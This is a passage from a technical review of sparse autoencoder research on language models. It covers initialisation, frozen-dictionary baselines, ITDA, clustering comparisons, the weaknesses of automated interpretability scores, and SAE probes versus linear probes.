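Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect in their centroids. Without centring, the average cosine between two centroids was 0.362 for Pythia-160M and 0.298 for DINOv2. Centring brought both averages to almost exactly zero. Any method that keeps its atoms near uncentred data will therefore seem more stable than it is, even if the atoms differ in everything except the mean.

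It is unclear whether this affected the original results. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the example notebook or its accompanying software library, but some of the published figures may have come from different code. This uncertainty doesn't affect the argument about shared starts, because the ablation used centred activations.

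### How far atoms move

Agreement between runs doesn't show how far training moved the atoms. Two runs with the same start could agree because training left their atoms where they began, or because it moved both sets a long way to the same new dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how far atoms moved from their starting directions in one JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160 and randomly initialized atoms. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, and most atoms had barely changed direction. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and the cosines between atoms and their starting directions were concentrated near 0.8 according to the paper's text, but near 1 according to its histogram caption. Explained variance at the end of training was 0.86.

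They propose that SAEs may operate in a "lazy training" regime, in which small adjustments to many weights lower the loss without giving the atoms new meanings. They test this idea further with SAEs whose atoms had to stay near their random starting values.

An atom can move substantially towards a feature and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. It keeps 0.8 of that direction and gains a component of 0.6 at right angles to it. If the new component points entirely towards one feature, the atom's cosine with that feature is about 0.6, far above the figure of about 0.09 for the closest random atom in a dictionary of this size. Two atoms that had moved this far towards the same feature from unrelated starts would have a cosine of only 0.36 with each other, well below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the atom would still look different in every run.

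The measurements also stop at 10% of training. The remaining 90% reduced the unexplained variance from 18% to 14%, and the atoms may have moved much further in that time.

Atoms clearly move further from their start in some other SAEs, so staying near it is not a general property of SAEs. The TopK runs of Brzozowski and Chung ended with an average cosine of 0.83 between closest atoms. If both atoms in a pair had moved from unrelated starts towards a common direction, each would have a cosine of only about 0.4 with its own start. Those runs used 50 million tokens, the same number that the JumpReLU SAE had processed after 10% of its training. The results don't contradict each other, because the SAEs differ in language model, sparsity rule and dictionary size (73,728 latents in one case and 4,096 in the other).

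Neither group measured how far atoms move when they are initialized from data. If these atoms move as slowly as those in the JumpReLU SAE, traces of the sampled activations should remain in the dictionary long after the error has mostly levelled off.

### Aligned training

Runs can also be made to agree more closely without sharing starting weights. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) change how the encoder depends on the atoms. For each latent, they calculate an alignment score, the dot product of its encoder direction w and its atom d. In released SAEs, many latents scored near 1 and many others near 0. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similar split in the cosines between encoder directions and atoms.

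Aligned training keeps the score at exactly 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free vector a, from which the method calculates the encoder direction:

$$w = a + \frac{1-a\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

For example, with d = (1, 0) and a = (0.4, 0.3), the encoder direction is (0.4, 0.3) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (1, 0.3), whose dot product with d is 1. If the latent's bias is zero and the input is d, the latent has value 1 and its output is d.

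An SAE that starts with atoms of length 1 and copies them into the encoder also has a score of 1 for every latent, but only at the start. Aligned training keeps every score at 1 until the end. It lets the encoder direction w differ from the decoder direction d, because w can have any component at right angles to d. The encoder can therefore learn to avoid responding to similar features. Forcing the two directions to stay equal also reduced the number of dead latents, but it made reconstruction worse.

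Brzozowski and Chung expect better agreement between runs because the constraint leaves fewer ways for an encoder direction and its atom to diverge. They tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents and k = 20. Aligned TopK runs with different seeds were closer to each other than ordinary runs were throughout training, and the difference appeared early. They plot this result as a curve without giving exact values.

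Some of that gain may come from having fewer dead latents. Aligned training left almost none, while about 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. The measure of agreement averages over all atoms, including those of dead latents, and these would not be expected to match between runs with different random starts. Comparing only live latents would show how much of the improvement remains.

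The evidence on interpretability is indirect. In an ordinary SAE, latents with higher alignment scores tended to have higher automated interpretability scores, but the correlation was only 0.32. That doesn't establish that forcing every alignment score to 1 makes latents clearer. In SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, aligned SAEs did better than ordinary ones on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SAEs were slightly better at an L0 of about 110 or less, and aligned ones were better above that.

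## Dictionaries that are fixed before training

To test whether training the atoms adds anything to the starting dictionary, one can fix the atoms in advance and train only the rest of the SAE. A more radical test is to store activations as atoms and use no gradient descent.

In earlier work on images, Coates and Ng found that a fixed dictionary of random patches was almost as useful for classification as a learned one. *A Study on Unsupervised Dictionary Learning and Feature Encoding for Action Classification* (2013) reports a similar result for recognising actions in videos. Randomly chosen training examples gave about the same accuracy as three kinds of learned dictionary. Dictionaries of random numbers did worse, except with a sparse coding encoder. These tests measured how useful the whole code was, but the individual latents in an SAE also need to mean something.

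### Three partly frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of the SAE alongside ordinary ones:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If a training step takes an atom past that limit, the method moves it back.
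- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts the atoms and the thresholds at which latents fire.

All versions trained on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order and with the same settings. The reasoning was that if the usual scores reflect learned features, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat versions that could learn much less.

These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Random guessing would score 0.5 on probing:

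| Version | Starting directions | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Uniform | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder | Covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
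| Frozen encoder | Uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder | Covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

Training the atoms improves reconstruction much more than it improves probing with one latent. It roughly doubles explained variance, from 0.430 to 0.852, but raises probing accuracy only from 0.669 to 0.721. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the SAE with fixed random atoms has about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

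The automated interpretability scores were also close. For each version, the researchers randomly sampled 200 latents that were not dead and tested each latent's description on 100 texts, half of which activated the latent. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. One partly frozen SAE had a latent for words that describe people as kind or otherwise good. The scores come from a single run, so their variation between seeds is unknown.

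In a smaller check, Korznikov and colleagues compared published SAEs for CLIP, a model of images and text, with untrained SAEs of the same shape that had random weights. They looked at the images that activated each latent. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no scores.

### What matching the covariance adds

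Comparing the two frozen decoders also tests data-driven initialisation, because only one of them contains information about the activations. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, matching the covariance closed a third of the gap between random and trained atoms in explained variance, and a little under half of the gap in single-latent probing.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, each time with BatchTopK and JumpReLU. In five of the six cases, matching the covariance raised the frozen decoder's explained variance by 11 to 16 percentage points. Across those five cases, probing accuracy rose in two, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Matching the covariance evidently helps a frozen decoder reconstruct activations, but there is little sign that it produces latents that detect concepts better.

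The sixth case, a JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3-8B, collapsed with the covariance-matched decoder. Its explained variance was 0.000 and its probing accuracy exactly 0.500 in every run, as one would expect if no latent ever fired. The fixed atoms are unlikely to be the whole cause, because a BatchTopK SAE with the same kind of atoms reached an explained variance of 0.426 on the same layer. BatchTopK always keeps some latents active, whereas JumpReLU can set all of them to zero.

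Matching also hurt the frozen encoders, most severely at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance fell much less on Llama-3-8B, from 0.424 to 0.408 with BatchTopK and from 0.473 to 0.414 with JumpReLU.

Fixing actual activations as the atoms and training an encoder for them would be a stronger test of starting from data, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't include this test.

### How close the match is

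According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The covariance-matched frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.659 on probing.

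The researchers' significance tests also suggest a looser match. They compared the trained SAE with each of the five restricted versions, using two sparsity rules and three layers, giving 30 comparisons per measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for causal editing. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results per measure.

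That leaves 19 of the 60 comparisons on probing and editing without a significant difference, which is about a third, though the paper reports roughly a quarter. With only three runs per version, the tests could easily miss a moderate difference, so a non-significant result doesn't establish that two SAEs are equally good. Ten of the 19 involve the soft-frozen decoder, whose atoms can still learn. Against versions with a completely fixed encoder or decoder, the trained SAE was significantly better in 39 of 48 comparisons.

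Some of the closest matches in causal editing can't show that random atoms are as good as learned ones, because the test barely separates a trained SAE from one that reproduces nothing. The RAVEL score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone. An edit that does nothing fails completely on the first and succeeds completely on the second, so it scores about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.491 and 0.512, including the fully trained ones. On Llama-3-8B the range was 0.482 to 0.533, and the collapsed SAE, which reproduces nothing, scored 0.485. Of the three cases, the editing scores are informative only on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the fixed decoders did clearly worse than the trained SAE.

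Probing with five latents also separates the versions better than probing with one. At layer 12, the trained BatchTopK SAE led the best frozen version by 2.9 percentage points with one latent and by 5.2 with five. Korznikov and colleagues use the five-latent test to answer the objection that an SAE may represent concepts through groups of latents even if single latents mean little. In their results, the best frozen version trailed by 3 to 8% across models and layers, which they consider too small a gap to support the objection. But the gap was larger with five latents than with one, and it was 12.6 points for the soft-frozen decoder.

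Even with these qualifications, the baselines show that a single-latent probing score of 0.69 is poor evidence that an SAE's atoms are features, because an SAE with random, untrained atoms can score within three points of a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a similar control, with five random-decoder SAEs alongside five trained ones.

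### How far a nearly fixed atom can turn

The soft-frozen decoder nearly equalled the trained SAE on interpretability and editing. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its atoms stay so close to their random starting directions that they are "mathematically unlikely to align with arbitrary semantic features". They calculate that a feature in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting atoms.

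The calculation is correct, but it gives only the chance that some atom could point in exactly the feature's direction. An atom can represent a large part of a feature without matching its direction. If an atom has a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction, it can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start.

If the start already has a cosine of c with the feature, the highest cosine that the atom can reach is

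$$0.8\,c + 0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

for any c below 0.8. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, since 1/√2304 = 1/48. An atom that starts at 0.02 can reach 0.62, about 30 times as much. The closest of the 73,728 atoms starts at about 0.09 and can reach 0.67. Any atom whose starting cosine isn't negative can reach at least 0.6, which is true of half the dictionary.

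A cosine of 0.6 is still a poor copy of a feature. Used alone at its best strength, the atom removes only 36% of the feature's squared length. Several such atoms do much better together, because their random parts mostly cancel while the feature adds up. If m atoms have all turned towards f from unrelated starts, their sum has a cosine with f of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+16/(9m)}}$$

This is 0.6 for one atom, 0.83 for four and 0.92 for ten. An SAE with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active at a time, could use several for a common feature.

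This may be how the soft-frozen SAE explains 78.5% of the variance. It would also fit the probing results. If the five latents most closely related to a concept all track the same feature, the last four add little information to a probe. Going from one latent to five raised probe accuracy by only 6 percentage points for the soft-frozen SAE, compared with 13 for the trained SAE. Nobody has checked directly whether the soft-frozen latents duplicate each other.

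Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits:

| Lowest permitted cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a feature at right angles to the start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (completely fixed) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

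They note that probing and editing scores change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, and take this as further evidence that the scores don't depend on learned directions. But the last row, from their main experiment, suggests that editing scores do. Letting atoms turn by just 18 degrees, the most that a limit of 0.95 allows, raised the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681 and closed 62% of the gap in explained variance between fixed and trained atoms. Much of what the atoms learn evidently requires only small turns. In probing, completely fixed atoms did at least as well as nearly fixed ones, though the differences are within the variation between seeds.

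The result therefore doesn't show that a dictionary of nearly random directions is as good as a learned one.

### What the encoder can still learn

The encoder can also still train when the decoder is frozen. A latent's encoder direction can turn towards inputs whose remaining error has a positive dot product with its atom, and away from inputs where the dot product is negative. A latent with a random atom can therefore still learn from the data when to fire.

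Probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' values, which come from the encoder. Freezing the decoder therefore affects these scores only indirectly, because the encoder has to suit the fixed atoms. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

The frozen encoder is a stricter test of whether latents learn when to fire, and it did worse. Its single-latent probing accuracy at layer 12 was 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE, and most of its latents scored below 0.7 on interpretability.

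One possible explanation for the 30% that did reach it is that random directions pick out real groups in the data. With an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on about one token in 460, and these are the tokens whose activations extend furthest along its direction. Tokens with similar meanings or contexts tend to have similar activations, so the tokens that make a latent fire will often have something in common. A description of what they share could then be accurate even though the SAE never learned the direction.

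No published reply seems to have challenged these experiments or repeated them with a different limit. However, Korznikov and colleagues have moderated their conclusion, which now fits the evidence better. An earlier abstract said that SAEs "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised paper says only that current measures can't confirm that a decomposition is meaningful, and it describes the findings as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

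### Stored activations as a dictionary

Random atoms are a deliberately poor choice. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, tried a fixed dictionary that was meant to be good. Their method, ITDA, collects activations one at a time:

1. Start with a small dictionary, for example of the most common activations.
2. Reconstruct the next activation from the atoms collected so far, using a fixed number of them.
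3. If the squared error exceeds a chosen threshold, rescale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.
4. Remove duplicates, and continue until the sample runs out.

A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary. Each atom keeps a label, which is the text and the token that it came from.

ITDA has no trained encoder either. It encodes an activation with *matching pursuit*, a method that some SAEs also use. Each step selects the one atom whose dot product with the part of the activation not yet reconstructed has the largest absolute value.

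Suppose the dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 2). The dot products are 1 and 2.2, so matching pursuit selects the second atom with a value of 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The dot products are now −0.32 and 0, so it next selects the first atom with a value of −0.32, which leaves (0, 0.24). The squared error is 0.24² ≈ 0.058. If the threshold were 0.05, ITDA would scale the activation to length 1 and add it as a new atom, (0.447, 0.894), which could then reproduce the activation exactly.

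The latents of an ordinary SAE are never below zero, so none could take the negative value in this example. In practice, fewer than one in 100,000 values were large and negative.

Datapoint initialisation picks activations at random, whereas ITDA picks those that its dictionary can't yet reproduce. ITDA's rule should help with rare features, which a random sample often misses. A feature that occurs on one token in 316,000 appears about three times in a million tokens, and ITDA will store the activation from the first occurrence if the reconstruction error is large enough. The same rule also lets in activations that are merely unusual.

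The more serious limitation is that the atoms never improve, because ITDA has no training that could separate the features within a stored activation. In one published example, ITDA breaks down an activation from layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, for the word "information" in a patent for a camera system. The atom with the largest value, 4.2, comes from a text about electronic imaging. Others come from patents for a composite material and a touch screen. An atom with a value of 2.0 comes from a text by someone who had looked for information about labour during pregnancy. The first few atoms seem to share the subject or style of the patent, and the last presumably shares only the word.

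The labels therefore help less than they might. Leask and colleagues describe an atom that came from an unremarkable word but responded most strongly to offers of homework help, the topic of the surrounding text. The label alone isn't enough to tell whether the atom responds to the word or the topic. Other atoms were easier to interpret, such as one from the word "surprising" that responded to expressions of surprise, but the researchers chose these examples by hand.

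### What ITDA costs and how well it works

ITDA needs far less data than an SAE. It reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs it was compared with had trained on hundreds of millions. Building a dictionary for GPT-2 small took about 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. The paper describes ITDA as 100 times faster, but these times make it 15 to 60 times faster. This efficiency made it possible to build dictionaries for Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card, once the activations had been collected.

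Coding new activations takes more computation than with an SAE, however. An SAE's encoder compares the input with each latent once. Matching pursuit, in the form the paper gives, compares what remains of the input with every atom at each step, so a code of 40 atoms takes about 40 times as many dot products for a dictionary of the same size.

The researchers tested ITDA's reconstructions by measuring how well a language model predicted text when it ran on them. On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Its automated interpretability scores were often similar to those of ReLU SAEs and lower than those of newer types of SAE. The researchers advise strong caution about these scores. They left out the two disentanglement tests from SAEBench, which rely on assumptions about SAE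 decoders that ITDA doesn't meet. They don't recommend replacing good existing SAEs with ITDA.

ITDA nevertheless supports part of the case for starting from data, because stored activations can do as well as an older type of trained SAE on small models without any training of the atoms. ITDA does worse than TopK, which suggests that training adds something, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the atoms, because the two methods also use different encoders. ITDA's encoder, matching pursuit, doesn't obviously make reconstruction worse, since SAEs that used it had the lowest error on SynthSAEBench.

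Fixed atoms can also be used to compare models in a way that trained ones can't. Every ITDA atom is a particular token in a particular text, so researchers can count the atoms that two models' dictionaries share. Leask and colleagues divided this count by the number of atoms that appear in either dictionary, and used the result to match corresponding layers in copies of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. This identified the right layer 88% of the time for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium. CKA, a standard measure of similarity between networks, was right 69% and 61% of the time. An earlier method that also describes activations by their similarity to fixed examples was right 87% and 78% of the time.

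### Clusters instead of latents

K-means centroids can also serve as a fixed dictionary, with each activation represented by a single centroid. Even a TopK SAE with k = 1 is slightly more flexible, because it can also scale its atom. In a small test on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters, *SplInterp* found that TopK SAEs had a lower squared error than k-means, but a higher error than a version of k-means that adds one direction of variation inside each cluster.

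Lower error doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE finds different concepts. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the concepts directly in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. They wanted to track how often people posted about different topics on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT over three years. They turned each of 137,154 posts into a single vector with an embedding model, then trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents and k = 4 on the vectors. A language model named the latents, which included login problems, jailbreaking and the use of ChatGPT for emotional support.

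To check whether their findings depended on the SAE, they also ran k-means with 128 clusters on the same vectors. They measured how similarly each latent and each cluster responded across the posts. A pair counted as matched if its similarity exceeded what they would expect after shuffling the responses at random. They did the same with 64 principal components, each split into a positive and a negative direction:

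| Alternative method | SAE latents with exactly one match | SAE latents in one-to-many or many-to-one matches | SAE latents without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 83 | 39 | 6 |
| Principal components | 76 | 42 | 10 |

K-means thus found some counterpart for 122 of the 128 latents, or 95%. It also found ten clusters with no counterpart in the SAE. All three methods found the topics most important to the study, such as therapy.

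However, a cluster and a latent count as a match if they are more similar than randomly shuffled data. This is a low threshold, and it doesn't require them to select the same posts. The paper defines a cluster's response as a negative squared distance and a match as a high cosine. An SAE's latents are never negative, so the cosines couldn't be positive unless the researchers rescaled the responses or the latents, which the description doesn't mention. The result is better evidence that the methods find overlapping topics than that a cluster can replace a particular latent.

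The setting also favoured k-means. Each vector summarised a whole post, and the SAE described it with only four latents from a dictionary of 128. Most posts are about one or two things, so assigning each to a single cluster loses little information. But an activation inside a language model may contain dozens of features at once, and k-means would have to describe them all with one centroid. Principal components did nearly as well as k-means, although they are usually a poor match for features in superposition. This suggests that almost any method can easily find a small set of broad topics.

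For a task like this one, Dai and colleagues could have used clusters without changing their main findings. The comparison is much weaker evidence about dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents, where SAEs are trained to find features too numerous and too mixed together for clustering to separate.

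## What interpretability scores show

An automated interpretability score of 0.9 means that a language model used a short description of a latent to predict correctly, for nine texts out of ten, whether the latent fires. Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.87 for partly frozen SAEs and 0.90 for trained ones, so a high score on its own is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

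### One scoring run

Take a latent that seems to respond to cooking. A scoring run of the kind used in SAEBench has four steps:

1. Run a large sample of text through the language model and the SAE, and collect texts on which the latent fires, including those on which it fires most strongly.
2. Show these texts to a second language model, the judge, which writes a description such as "recipes and cooking instructions".
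3. Give the judge the description and a shuffled set of new texts, and have it mark the ones on which it expects the latent to fire.
4. Compare the marks with what the latent actually does.

Suppose the latent fires on 8 of 20 new texts. The judge marks 7 of those 8 and wrongly marks 1 of the other 12. It is right about 18 of the 20, so the score is 0.9.

The score depends on the share of texts on which the latent fires, so scores from tests with different shares aren't comparable. A judge that marked none of the 20 texts would score 0.6 here, where the latent fired on 8, and 0.8 if it had fired on only 4.

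### A good score for the wrong direction

The score depends only on the latent's values. Swapping atoms between latents would ruin the reconstruction but leave every score unchanged. Replacing the weights in the layers above the SAE with random numbers wouldn't change the scores either. A high score therefore can't establish that the network uses the latent's direction.

A latent can also score well when its encoder direction is inaccurate. Suppose 1% of texts are about cooking and their activations form a cluster. The centre of this cluster lies 20 standard deviations from the centre of all other texts, along a direction f, and both groups vary equally in every direction. A latent whose encoder direction is more than 70 degrees away from f, with a cosine of 0.3, still separates the two groups by 6 standard deviations. If its threshold is 4 standard deviations above the centre of the other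 texts, it fires on 97.7% of cooking texts and on 0.003% of the rest. In a test where half of the texts make the latent fire, a judge who always recognises cooking and predicts that the latent fires only on those texts would be right 99.8% of the time.

Few real groups of texts are likely to be so far apart. But similar inputs tend to have similar activations even in an untrained network, so an SAE trained on its activations might score well too.

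### SAEs on randomised transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a version with every weight replaced by Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix
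- a version randomised in the same way, except for the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the matching output weights
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, instead of the token's usual embedding

In the control, a word such as "small" has no consistent representation, so its latents should be nearly impossible to describe.

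Heap and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 describe 100 latents from each SAE. They then tested the descriptions with *fuzzing*, in which the model sees texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent fires on those tokens. They summarise the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correctly marked example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

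On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also generally closer between the trained and randomised models than between either and the control. The pattern held for two of the models when the researchers trained SAEs on ten times as much data. It was weaker in small models, where randomised versions scored relatively low. That may be why Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random weights.

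Another of their checks suggests that the score is also a poor indicator of reconstruction quality. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with k = 4 and only twice as many latents as dimensions reconstructed much worse than the standard SAEs but had similar interpretability scores.

The latents themselves were different. One latent in layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or sports shoes. It tracks a token and not a meaning. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculate an entropy for each latent:

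$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, within its strongest examples. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1.

Entropy rose towards the later layers in trained models, but in randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Trained models also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which fire on many different tokens that have something describable in common. In randomised models, latents with higher entropy generally scored lower. Entropy combined with the score separates trained from randomised models much better than the average score does. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness, though, because a latent that fires on random tokens also has high entropy.

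Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores. The first is that the structure comes from the text. If the input is x = Dz, with a sparse z, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse z still describes the data, so an SAE can recover it. The second explanation is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. When the researchers passed either word vectors or Gaussian noise through a small random network, the outputs were easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. They did not determine which explanation matters more for transformers.

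The revised paper, from January 2026, limits its conclusion to average scores and says that SAEs may still learn more from trained models than from random ones. It cites work on chess by Adam Karvonen and others, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Both studies are compatible with SAEs finding real features. They differ only on whether a given measure can detect the difference between trained and random models. The chess study's measure used known facts about the board instead of a judge's descriptions.

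### Latents that miss fitting texts

A latent can also score well while failing to fire on most of the texts it should detect. Suppose a concept appears in a fraction p of texts, and the latent fires on a fraction s of those and on nothing else. If half of the test texts make the latent fire and the other half are random texts on which it stays silent, a perfect judge would score about

$$1-\frac{p\,(1-s)}{2}$$

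With p = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the latent misses nine out of ten texts that contain the concept and still scores above 0.995. The judge makes a mistake only when the test includes one of the missed texts, which is rare.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured s directly. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts on which it fires, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts made the latent fire. They gave GPT-4.1-mini no description of the latent, because descriptions were sometimes too general and the new texts were less likely to make the latent fire when one was included.

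In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most latents had high sensitivity, but sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth.

To test whether sensitivity was low because the new texts were poor imitations, human raters compared texts with a latent's examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its examples, nearly the same as the 83% for texts that do activate it.

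Only 6% of the high-scoring latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, but this is weak evidence about rare latents or those that depend on a long context. Tian and colleagues had excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, as well as those that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they had sampled.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as dictionary size increased in seven types of SAE from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, and was generally higher when more latents were active. Absorption would produce the same pattern, since it also gets worse when dictionaries are larger and fewer latents are active. For example, a latent can be well described as representing words that start with S but be insensitive because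 it doesn't activate on words like "short".

### Interpretability and steering

The interpretability score doesn't depend on the atom, so there is no strong reason to expect it to predict how well the atom steers the language model. Wang and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak relationship between interpretability and steering. A judge gave the steered output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

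The relationship between interpretability and steering depended on sparsity. Among the SAEs with an L0 of about 50, the two rankings put 77% of pairs in the same order. At an L0 of about 520, they put only 39% in the same order, which is less than chance. With 15 SAEs in each group, only the result at an L0 of about 50 was statistically significant.

Choosing which latents to keep made a larger difference. Keeping those that most changed how confident the model was about its next token raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B. An average over all latents evidently includes many that hardly affect the output, however clear their descriptions are.

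The near-zero correlation that Wang and colleagues found after this selection is between interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score. An SAE that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100% but steers better. The result therefore doesn't establish that interpretability is irrelevant among the latents that steer best.

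### Detecting known concepts

Besides steering, a practical use of SAEs is detecting a concept such as harmful intent. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. An SAE's latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain more information than it does. A classifier that uses the latents can outperform a linear probe only if they make the concept easier to learn from limited data or help the classifier work better on unfamiliar data.

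In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they had trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts from a different distribution. The classifiers that used SAEs did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team reduced its fundamental research on SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison. According to Peng and colleagues' position paper, it covered 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and included versions with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Classifiers trained on SAE latents didn't outperform those trained on the activations in any of these settings. SAEs at first seemed useful for finding spurious correlations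 and poor-quality data, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others, gave similar results for 500 concepts. According to Peng and colleagues, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting concepts, and both prompting and fine-tuning beat it at steering.

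The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that probing is the wrong test. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes, because using a few understandable concepts doesn't necessarily make a classifier generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. The team member added that the decision to cut back also rested on several other failed applications and on known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity.

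A good dictionary can still lose to a probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly the concept in question, and the network may represent something slightly different. But a dictionary that contained a clean latent for harmful intent should have come close to matching the probe.

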